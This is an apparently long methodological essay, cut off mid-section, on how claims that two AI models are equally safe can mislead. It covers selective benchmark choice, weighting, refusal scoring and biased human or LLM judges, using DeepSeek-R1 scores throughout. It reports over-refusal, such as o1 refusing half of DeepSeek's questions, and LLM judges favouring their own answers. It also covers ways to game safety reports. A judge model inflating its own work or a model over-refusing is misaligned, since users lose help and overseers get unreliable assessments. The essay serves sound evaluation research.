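A test supports a claim only about the kinds of prompts it contains, no matter how many it has. A developer that chooses its own tests can therefore change the conclusion without reporting a false number. DeepSeek's scores for R1 on six public safety benchmarks illustrate this. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists them all, so anyone can recalculate the averages with a different selection of benchmarks.

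### R1 on six public benchmarks

SimpleSafetyTests consists of blunt requests about severe harms such as suicide and child abuse. BBQ tests for social bias, and Anthropic Red Team reuses attacks that people wrote against one of Anthropic's models. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Do-Not-Answer covers 61 kinds of risk, including bad medical advice. HarmBench, which Cisco also used, includes requests for copyrighted text. On each benchmark, a higher score indicates safer behavior.

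| Benchmark | R1 with filters | R1, bare | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 97.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BBQ | 96.6 | 96.6 | 95.1 | 97.3 | 92.1 | 95.4 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 96.2 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| XSTest | 95.3 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 97.9 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 94.8 | 94.8 | 90.6 | 86.2 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
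| HarmBench | 89.3 | 35.0 | 72.7 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| Average of all six | 95.0 | 85.9 | 92.2 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| Average without HarmBench | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 96.8 | 97.8 |

DeepSeek gives bare R1 a separate score only on HarmBench and uses the same five other scores to calculate both versions' averages. The whole nine-point difference between R1's two averages therefore comes from HarmBench.

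Averaged over all six tests, R1 with filters is 2.8 points ahead of GPT-4o and bare R1 is 6.3 points behind. Without HarmBench, all three tie at 96.1. A developer with six scores can report any of 63 selections, and bare R1 beats GPT-4o in 15 of them. Bare R1 is at least 6 points behind in every selection that includes HarmBench, and either ahead or less than 3 points behind in the rest.

Leaving out HarmBench also drops o1 to last place, although o1 had the lowest unsafe-response rate of any rival in DeepSeek's jailbreak test.

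DeepSeek included HarmBench in its average, published the score without filters and acknowledged "a significant performance gap" on that test. A less candid developer could have published only the other five benchmark scores, and every number in its report would still have been accurate.

### Does copyright excuse the HarmBench score?

DeepSeek blamed R1's low HarmBench score mainly on copyright questions. Many people would consider writing out song lyrics much less serious than helping someone build a bomb, so this explanation could be a good reason to discount the score.

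Copyright prompts can't account for most of bare R1's failures if DeepSeek used the standard text prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists 400 items, and 100 of the 400 text prompts in the public set concern copyright. Bare R1's score of 35.0 means it failed on about 260 prompts. Even if it failed on every copyright prompt, it also failed on about 160 of the other 300, or 53%. GPT-4o failed on about 109 prompts in total, so its failure rate on those 300 was at most about 36%. Even under the assumptions most favourable to DeepSeek, bare R1's failure rate on requests unrelated to copyright is about 17 points higher than GPT-4o's.

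The explanation works better when R1's chain of thought is hidden. Bare R1 then scored 58.0, with about 168 failures. If 100 of those were about copyright, R1 failed on only 23% of the other prompts and might even have done better than GPT-4o. But anyone who runs the downloaded weights can read the chain of thought, including any dangerous instructions in it.

DeepSeek could settle the matter by publishing HarmBench scores for every model with the copyright prompts removed. Those scores would be a reasonable addition for a buyer who cares only about violence and hacking, but they wouldn't justify setting aside the other 300 prompts, and the full score should stay in the report. DeepSeek's own list of harms includes intellectual property infringement, so the company can't easily argue that copyright doesn't belong in a safety test.

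### Weights and reference models

Anyone who averages different tests has to decide how much each one counts. DeepSeek weighted its six benchmarks equally. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts and Anthropic Red Team has 995, so each prompt in SimpleSafetyTests counts about ten times as much as one in Anthropic Red Team. R1 scored one point below GPT-4o on SimpleSafetyTests, a difference of one prompt.

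Counting every question equally would be no better, because BBQ would make up more than nine-tenths of the pooled score. The full version examined in *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) has 58,492 questions. Bare R1 would score about a point higher than GPT-4o because it did slightly better on social bias, which BBQ measures, and R1's HarmBench result would barely affect its score.

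The choice of reference model also matters. DeepSeek rated bare R1 against a version of GPT-4o that was the oldest of the four rival models in the table and had the lowest average. That version also had the highest unsafe-response rate of the four on DeepSeek's own questions, with and without jailbreaks. Qwen2.5, whose weights are also public, would have been a more natural reference for someone choosing a model to download, and bare R1 was 9.4 points behind it. DeepSeek published the scores for all four rivals, so readers can make the other comparisons.

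A developer that uses an older reference model should name that model when claiming the new one is about as safe, and avoid broader phrases such as "other frontier models".

### Old tests and familiar questions

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when most strong models score close to the maximum. Stanford AIMS Lab marks HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and XSTest as saturated. A developer that reported those four tests for a new model would have a good chance of matching nearly any rival's scores.

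HarmBench's saturation needs a qualification because the name covers more than one test. The Stanford results come from HELM, a public testing platform that sends each harmful request to the model directly. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different judge. A model can do well on the HELM version and badly on the original, so a report that doesn't specify the version leaves out important information.

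Another weakness of public tests is that a model may have seen the questions in training. Suppose a model has learned to refuse the exact wording of 60% of a benchmark's prompts, and gives unsafe answers to 10% of the rest. Its unsafe-response rate would be 4% on the benchmark but 10% on new prompts of the same kind.

In mathematics, DeepSeek conceded that variations of published problems might have entered R1's training data despite its precautions, so it also tested the model on a competition released after training. For safety, the closest equivalent is its in-house set of 1,120 questions. Bare R1 and GPT-4o both averaged 96.1 on five public tests, but each gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of the in-house questions. Those questions may have been harder, and DeepSeek judged the answers differently, so the drop doesn't prove that either model had learned the public ones.

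### Refusals belong in the comparison

In DeepSeek's in-house test, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar unsafe-response rates, 9.0% and 10.7%, but o1 refused 50.4% of the questions while Claude refused 3.6%. The unsafe-response rates alone would not show this difference in behavior.

Many of these refusals were avoidable, though they are not strictly false refusals because the questions were about risky subjects. Claude gave safe answers to 85.7% of the questions, so on at least 36% of them o1 refused and Claude answered safely. A person asking about self-harm or a legal problem might have needed an answer.

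How much a refusal is worth can change which model looks safer. In its multilingual test, DeepSeek gave a refusal four-fifths of the credit for a safe answer. Applying that rule and two simpler ones to the in-house results gives these scores out of 100:

| Model | Refusal earns nothing | Refusal earns four-fifths | Refusal earns full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
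| o1 | 40.6 | 80.9 | 91.0 |
| R1 with filters | 64.2 | 86.0 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| R1, bare | 69.2 | 73.7 | 74.8 |

R1 without filters scores 8 points higher than GPT-4o if refusals get no credit and 3 points lower if they get full credit. The two models swap places when a refusal gets about 72% of the credit for a safe answer. R1 with filters moves from third place to first as the credit for refusals rises from none to full. No single value for a refusal is right for every use, so a developer should report unsafe answers and refusals separately.

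The best evidence about false refusals comes from harmless prompts. XSTest includes some, but it combines them with unsafe requests in a single score, and o1 scored 97.0 on it despite refusing half of DeepSeek's questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* uses separate sets of harmless but sensitive prompts and toxic prompts, so a model that refuses everything will fail the harmless set. According to Scale Labs, which publishes its leaderboard, *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs every adversarial prompt about national security and public safety risks with a corresponding harmless one, and reports separate scores for risk and over-refusal.

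FORTRESS also shows how much R1's standing depends on the choice of test. R1 had the highest risk score of the models tested, 78.05, yet R1 and GPT-4o look very similar on the HELM scores that DeepSeek collected in April 2025. DeepSeek could not have used FORTRESS then, because it came out in June.

### How developers have chosen

Developers have often reported different safety tests, which makes their models hard to compare. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) described the tests in developers' reports as "relatively narrow and idiosyncratic". They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. In response, they ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models. DeepSeek later took four of its six scores from this project and ran the fifth benchmark, HarmBench, itself.

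Safety reporting still lags behind capability reporting. In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish results on standard capability benchmarks, while responsible-AI benchmarking is growing but not keeping up.

A developer can also select among versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. The site let a few companies test several versions privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, trying ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. The researchers also entered several private versions on the real site and saw large gains, even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

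Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' preferences, not by safety, but the same statistical problem applies to safety tests. If a developer runs a safety test with a standard error of 1 point on ten equally safe versions, the best score will be about 1.5 points better than that version's true score, on average. Choosing the safest of ten versions is sensible when they differ in safety, but the developer should test the winner again on new prompts and report the second result.

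*Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores across dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. Companies could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. On a benchmark that mostly measures capability, two equally capable models will also look about equally safe, even if one had much less safety training.

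A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. A more capable model may understand requests better and recognise harmful ones more reliably, which would be a real improvement. Some safety scores also don't rise with capability. R1 outscored its sibling V3 by 84.0 to 75.9 on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, but without filters it scored 35.0 on HarmBench and V3 scored 67.0. On BBQ they scored almost the same, 96.6 and 96.7. This small comparison suggests that HarmBench measures something other than capability, which is another reason to keep it in R1's average.

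### What the usual benchmarks leave out

Prandi and colleagues asked how well common benchmarks cover the dangers described in the EU's Code of Practice, a document that helps developers of the most powerful models comply with the EU's AI Act. They chose five benchmarks from the public documentation of five large developers and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions. The researchers checked a language model's labels against experts' labels on 597 questions, then used the model to sort every question by the capabilities and tendencies it tests.

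The researchers then grouped the results under the four main risks in the Code:

| Risk | Questions assigned | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on persuading or deceiving people |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on weapons knowledge |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
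| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading human oversight |

Even the one high figure is weak evidence about manipulation, because Prandi and colleagues counted questions about false statements and social bias under that heading. Most of the questions about false statements are factual questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and a model isn't manipulating anyone when it gets a chemical's boiling point wrong.

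The labels for rarer dangers are also doubtful. The program labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly the same number as testing false statements. The expert check included only 30 of the exam's questions, so it may have missed a systematic mistake.

A larger limitation is the study's choice of benchmarks. MMLU and BBQ supply almost 90% of the questions. Prandi and colleagues left HarmBench out of their six benchmarks, along with SecureBio, a biology risk test that they found OpenAI and Anthropic had also used. The study therefore can't show that nobody tests for weapons or loss of control, but it does show that a developer who based a claim of similar safety on these popular benchmarks alone would have little evidence about the risks the EU considers gravest.

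### Hidden prompts and rules set in advance

Keeping prompts secret makes it harder for developers to train on them. Scale Labs uses a private set alongside the public FORTRESS data. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan keeps the questions in its own benchmarks private. But when a tester sends a hidden prompt to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives a copy, so the tester has to trust the developer not to train on it.

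A hidden test can still be unfair if its writers developed the prompts by attacking one of the models being compared. For another evaluation, Scale Labs had its red-teamers write 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without targeting a particular model. The person who selected the final prompts had not helped to write them and had not seen any model's responses. A developer could take the same precautions in its own tests with little extra work.

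Developers could also commit in writing, before they see any scores, to the benchmarks and their versions, the reference model, the weights in any average, and how they will count refusals. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial. Dated public registration is best, because a private plan released with the results is weak evidence that the choices were made first.

Fixed tests can become outdated, which is a good reason to add new ones but not to drop old ones silently. A developer could rerun the safety tests from its previous release report and explain any it leaves out. If a test is saturated, reporting both models' near-perfect scores one last time takes little effort, and if the new model does worse, readers will want to know.

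### Letting outsiders choose

A developer has less opportunity to pick favourable tests when an outside organisation chooses them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's test of the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It seems unlikely that all four developers would have published this test themselves.

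Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, runs them on new models and says it publishes every result. By late November 2026 it had reports on 78 models. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse each covered 54 models, but its test of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks covered only 20. Two models may therefore have few results in common even when the same outside group tests both. A comparison should use only the tests run on both models.

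Outside testers have interests of their own, as Cisco and the US Commerce Department did in the dispute over R1, which is a reason to use several and to publish how they chose their tests. Letting the developer choose all the tests would be worse. A good compromise is for the developer to report its own tests in full and for outsiders to add some, without telling the developer which prompts they will use.

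### Composite indices

An index combines several tests into one number, which is convenient for buyers but hides many choices about what to include and how much each part counts. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, introduced a Safety Index on December 1 in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index covered 56 models at launch.

The index has five components, none of them among DeepSeek's six benchmarks. Four adapt public evaluations: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaking techniques. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses, which gets more weight, with the share of harmless requests it answers.

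The weight an index gives to refusing harmful requests can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 95%. In a weighted average where refusals count double, the second model leads by 88.3 to 83.3. If refusals count five times as much, the first model leads by 89.2 to 86.7. Two models can also get the same score with very different balances of caution and helpfulness, so equal scores wouldn't show that they are equally safe.

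Artificial Analysis chose to start with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The first version covers areas such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response depends more on judgment or context. This makes the results easier to interpret, but they can't support a general claim that one model is as safe as another. By contrast, one of the six tests in DeepSeek's table was entirely about bias.

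Industry partners helped identify the harms of most concern. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both release AI models, worked with Artificial Analysis on the wider list of risks behind the index. Scale, Gray Swan and Cisco are among the supporters. There is no sign that any of them shaped the index to favour a particular model, but their role is relevant to anyone who treats it as an independent choice of tests.

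Like CAISI in its refusal tests of GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models locally, without added filters. R1 would therefore be tested without added filters. This suits the stated purpose of simulating a motivated attacker, but a business that plans to add its own filters to an open model would need a different test.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes a similarly named index, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade companies rather than models from A to F on safety and security. Two companies with the same grade could sell models with very different unsafe-response rates.

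Any index also has to change as its tests become less informative. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised a separate ranking, its Decision Index. It removed WildGuardTest, a safety test, because of saturation, and raised the share of private data from 25% to 45% to discourage gaming. Both changes are sensible, but scores from the old and new versions are not comparable. A developer that cites an index should therefore name the version, run both models on it, and publish the score for each component.

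## Who or what should judge the answers?

A comparison of two models can mislead if the judge marks one more harshly than the other, even when both answer the same well-chosen prompts. Developers once relied mainly on people to judge answers and now often use other language models, but both kinds of judge make mistakes.

### Meta's human raters

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot with public weights, and suggested that it might be a suitable substitute for closed models such as ChatGPT. Meta relied on human raters to support the safety part of this claim. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with about 2,000 hostile prompts, 1,351 of them single questions and 623 longer conversations. Three raters scored each answer from 1 (a severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a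 1 or 2.

Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were comparable to or lower than ChatGPT's. Agreement among the raters ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches, where 1 is perfect agreement. The raters agreed less about models with many violations, such as Vicuna, than about models with few, so their ratings were less reliable for some models than for others.

Meta warned that its content standards were "likely to be biased towards" its own models. It had used the same safety categories to train Llama 2-Chat and to collect the test prompts, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow different rules. Meta's standards could also count against its own model. Llama 2-Chat had relatively more violations for unqualified advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional", an omission that another company might not count as a violation. In some comparisons, Meta also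 used GPT-4 as a second judge because it was not subject to Meta's guidance.

### Choosing and instructing raters

Neither model's developer should write the raters' guidelines alone. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that no definition of harm is valid everywhere, so fair comparisons should use only content that most or all developers forbid. They point out that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are legal in some places. Their rule is fair to developers, but it leaves out harms that developers disagree about, which may matter to a buyer.

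Rating guidelines also have to cover more than whether the model complied. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activity. They found that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. A rater who marked every helpful answer as unsafe would therefore penalise a model for answers the policy allows.

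Experts should judge answers about technical harms. Someone without training in chemistry can see that a model agreed to describe a synthesis, but not whether the synthesis would work. Answers about mental health need expert raters too. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study for the AILuminate benchmark in which a psychiatry group at Stanford labelled answers about suicide and self-harm, to catch unacceptable ones that an average rater might miss.

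Raters may disagree about insults, stereotypes and politics because they have different values, and training the raters won't remove those differences. In 2023, Google researchers published DICES, a dataset in which more than 100 people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. A panel of three can't represent that variety. If a fifth of the population finds an answer harmful and a tester picks three raters at random, most of the panel will rate it harmful only about 10% of the time.

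A tester can calculate unsafe-response rates only from answers with a settled label, as the Chinese safety benchmark *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) does. The tester should then also report how many answers were disputed for each model, because the number can differ a lot. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), many answers from OpenAI's o3-mini were borderline and hard to classify, whereas most of R1's unsafe answers were clear. Leaving out disputed answers would exclude more of o3-mini's answers than R1's.

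Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. Chatbot Arena, for example, hides the models' names until a visitor has voted. Hiding names doesn't fully work if one model has a recognisable style, but it takes almost no effort. Raters who are checking an automated judge also shouldn't see its verdict before giving their own.

Finally, testers should report how often raters agreed and how much of that agreement chance could explain. If two raters each call 5% of answers unsafe at random, they will still agree about 90% of the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

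κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *CourtGuard* (2026) used a version of kappa for more than two raters. Its three human raters all agreed on 92% of answers to one set of jailbreaks, but kappa was only 0.53. On another set they all agreed on 80% of answers, yet kappa was higher, at 0.73.

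### How a judge's mistakes create a difference

The judge formula given earlier combines two kinds of mistake. With α as the true rate of harmful answers, c as the share of them that the judge catches (its true-positive rate) and f as the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate),

measured rate = c × α + f × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues' example of two equally unsafe systems that score 46% and 60% is easier to follow with counts. Each system gives 1,000 answers, of which 500 are harmful:

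| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 380 of 500 (c = 76%) | 450 of 500 (c = 90%) |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 80 of 500 (f = 16%) | 150 of 500 (f = 30%) |
| Correct verdicts | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

A tester who reported only that the judge was 80% accurate for both systems would give readers no hint of the problem.

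When harmful answers are rare, false positives matter most. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 2% of the time, and the judge catches 95% of the harmful answers from both. If it wrongly flags 3% of one model's acceptable answers and 5% of the other's, the measured rates are 4.8% and 6.8%. The judge is right about at least 95% of each model's answers, but its errors create a 2-point gap between two equally safe models. That gap is twice the 1-point margin that a developer might reasonably choose at such a low rate.

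Judges do make more errors on some models than on others. In OpenAI's exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI's judge wrongly marked polite redirections by Claude models as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier case in which two judges often marked a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gives enough figures to estimate the size of the effect. It tested whether AI agents become less safe when they can remember earlier tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. A person checked 855 pairs of answers and found that the judge had wrongly marked as unsafe about 35 answers written without memory and 112 written with it. Relying on the judge alone would have exaggerated the harm done by memory by about 9 percentage points on these pairs.

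### Correcting the score

If a tester knows c and f, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − f) / (c − f).

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI judges. People label a sample of the answers. The tester compares their labels with the judge's verdicts to estimate c and f, then uses the formula to correct the score on the full test. In the 46% and 60% example, the corrected scores are (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which both equal 50%.

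The correction makes the result less precise, because c and f are themselves estimates. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + α² × c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (c − f)²

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of answers that the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and acceptable answers that people labelled. Dividing by (c − f)² hurts most when the judge is poor. If c − f is 0.6, as here, the standard error grows by two-thirds even before the uncertainty in c and f is added.

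Suppose the judge scores 1,000 answers from each system, and people label 100 harmful and 100 acceptable ones from each. Without correction for the judge's errors, the 95% interval for the gap between the systems runs from about 10 to 18 points, which is narrow but wrong. With correction, the interval is centred near zero and extends about 15 points in each direction. The correction removes a false difference, but the interval is still far too wide to show that the systems are within 5 points of each other.

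Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin and 80% power would need about 2,100 human labels per system with this correction, compared with about 1,240 using people alone. A judge this weak isn't worth using with this correction, although a better one could save a lot of work. Lee and colleagues likewise find that judges beat a human-only evaluation only under certain conditions.

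When failures are rare, a simpler approach is often practical, in which people read every answer the judge flags and remove the false positives. In the example with measured rates of 4.8% and 6.8%, that would mean reading only about 48 and 68 answers out of every 1,000. People would still need to read a random sample of the answers that passed, to estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed.

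### Each model needs its own labels

Measuring a judge's errors on one model and using them to correct the scores of both saves money, but it can make the comparison less accurate. In the example above, applying the first system's error rates to the second would put the second system's estimated true rate at 73% and widen the false gap from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real models. He compared Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers, so the true gap was available for checking. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

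| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction gave an estimate with little stated uncertainty, but it was further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate. PPI++ starts with the rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the other answers. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. The judge was too weak, with a difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

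This was a test of accuracy, not safety, and Fiedler chose biology partly because the judge did badly there. But in mathematics, where the judge did better and the models were almost exactly tied, Qwen still appeared clearly ahead, both in the uncorrected verdicts and after the shared correction. Claims of equal safety often involve such near-ties. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when those rates differ between models or the judge is poor.

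### Tests of automated safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four widely used safety judges were, on average, only slightly more accurate than guessing. The study attacked four open-weight models with prompts from HarmBench and collected 6,642 human labels. It then tested the judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. HarmBench's own judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to undisguised requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

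The title overstates what this means for an ordinary benchmark. The researchers labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which make up most results and which any judge should get right. The study therefore shows that judges are bad at hard cases, which can still decide a close comparison, particularly if one model produces more of them. The tested judges were also specialised and fairly old, and a strong general model with a good marking guide may do better.

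A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge could therefore have an adequate average accuracy across all subjects but still be too inaccurate on financial advice for a bank to use.

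*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), found that a language model with a single clear marking guide sometimes matched or beat non-expert people at grading, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The comparison was a small pilot on essays and biology answers, so it doesn't establish that the method works for judging harm. The researchers still treat expert graders as the standard and advise testers to check automated judges against them.

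*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude to judge answers from five models made by other companies. On 185 answers, Claude and a person who hadn't seen its verdicts agreed well on which were unsafe (kappa 0.86). On another 250, Claude and GPT-4o agreed 95.2% of the time, but kappa was 0.67. Those figures imply that each judge flagged roughly 20 answers as unsafe, with only about 14 in common.

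Judges can also agree on which models are safer while disagreeing about how large the differences are. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), three judges gave different unsafe-response rates, but their rankings of the models correlated at 0.95 to 0.98. That may be enough to choose the safest of many models, but not to show that two models are within 2 points of each other, which depends on the rates themselves.

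### Judges that favour their relatives

A developer that uses its own model to judge its own and a rival's answers has a conflict of interest, and the model itself may favor its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this bias in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using tasks where software could check whether a verdict was right. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing work as failing work from unrelated models. Yet 97% of all its verdicts were right, so high overall accuracy doesn't rule out a strong bias.

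Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points on a medical benchmark without a mechanical answer key. Criteria that penalise an answer for something bad were more vulnerable than criteria that reward something good. This is worrying for safety testing, which mostly looks for bad content. However, two Llama models were harsher on their own answers than on those of other models.

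A judge may give its own answers higher marks because they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore argues for comparing a judge's marks with independent reference judgments. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) similarly had judges from several model families rank the same medical answers. Judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that GPT and Claude judges tended to favour models from their own families.

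Some newer tests found little or no such effect. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 used a fixed guide to mark their own and each other's answers, and neither noticeably favoured itself. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern among its three judges. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found none in mental-health conversations, but its two judges agreed at most about 60% of the time on any model, and that much disagreement could hide a moderate bias.

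The evidence that AI models favor their own answers is stronger when they judge quality than when they judge safety. Testers still have little reason to risk this bias, since a judge from a third company is usually available. An outside judge can still make other errors, such as misreading one model's style.

### AILuminate's panel

MLCommons uses a panel of language models to judge answers in its AILuminate benchmark, partly so that no single judge can favour systems from its own developer. Some members are safety classifiers with extra training for the benchmark, and others are general models with detailed instructions. To train and check the panel, MLCommons hired two companies to label answers, each by a majority vote of three raters. It keeps the panel's membership secret so that developers can't use the same models to filter their systems' answers, which could give a system a perfect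 score without making it perfectly safe.

Panels of judges help, but only partly. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five families of models reduced self-preference without eliminating it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found prompts on which judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. CAREBench's panel had a kappa of only 0.55 with human raters.

MLCommons tuned AILuminate's panel to miss as few violations as possible, accepting many false positives. This is a sensible choice for a company deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough to release. Ghosh and colleagues call the panel's mistakes the largest source of error they have observed, but say the effect on grades is much smaller because the panel judges the reference system in the same way.

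That reassurance is only partly right, because panel errors that are equally common on both systems still pull the ratio of violation rates towards 1, just as they shrink the gap in percentage points. Suppose the reference system violates the rules in 1% of answers and a new system in 2%, and the panel catches 97% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers from both. The measured rates are then about 3.9% and 4.9%. The new system actually has twice as many violations and should get a "Fair", but the measured ratio is 1.24, so it gets a "Good", the grade for systems similar to the reference.

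The human labels behind the panel also have limits. MLCommons wrote the guidelines in American English, in line with US cultural norms, and without a public comment period. It acknowledges that its raters needed clearer instructions.

### DeepSeek's 95%

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to judge answers from R1 and several rivals, including the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It used the same judge for HarmBench after finding that a smaller model gave unreliable verdicts. If the judge favoured the earlier version of GPT-4o, R1 would have looked worse by comparison, so DeepSeek can't be accused of picking a judge to flatter its own model.

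DeepSeek checked a sample of the verdicts on its own questions and found that more than 95% matched human assessments. Chance doesn't explain this level of agreement. If the sample resembled R1's results on plain questions (about 69% of answers safe, 25% unsafe and 6% refused), 95% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.89, which is very good.

But the figure doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate for each model, or whether it tended to be too harsh or lenient. The measured unsafe-response rates on plain questions were 25.2% for R1 without filters and 22.0% for GPT-4o. If 5% of the verdicts on each model were wrong, and all the errors went against R1 and in favour of GPT-4o, the true rates would be 20.2% and 27.0%, making R1 the safer model. If all the errors went the other way, R1 would be about 13 points worse. Neither extreme is likely, but even a modest imbalance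 in the errors could erase a 3-point gap.

The figure also doesn't show how many answers people checked, who those people were, or whether they had already seen GPT-4o's verdicts. It doesn't show how well the judge did on jailbreaks either, for which DeepSeek changed the judge's instructions. Jailbroken answers can be especially hard to judge. Still, GPT-4o refused far more of the jailbreak prompts than R1 without filters did, so it would take very large judging errors to explain the 55-point difference between their unsafe-response rates on those prompts.

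DeepSeek could resolve most of this with a small table for each model on each test, counting the answers called unsafe by both people and GPT-4o, by people only, by GPT-4o only, and by neither.

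## Against which attackers, and with which safeguards, must the models be equal?

In DeepSeek's tests, the rates of unsafe answers from R1 without filters and GPT-4o differed by about 3 percentage points on plain questions and 55 points under jailbreaks. A claim of equal safety therefore has to specify an attacker, since these two models were nearly equal for an ordinary user but very unequal for someone trying to get past their refusals.

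### Defining the attacker

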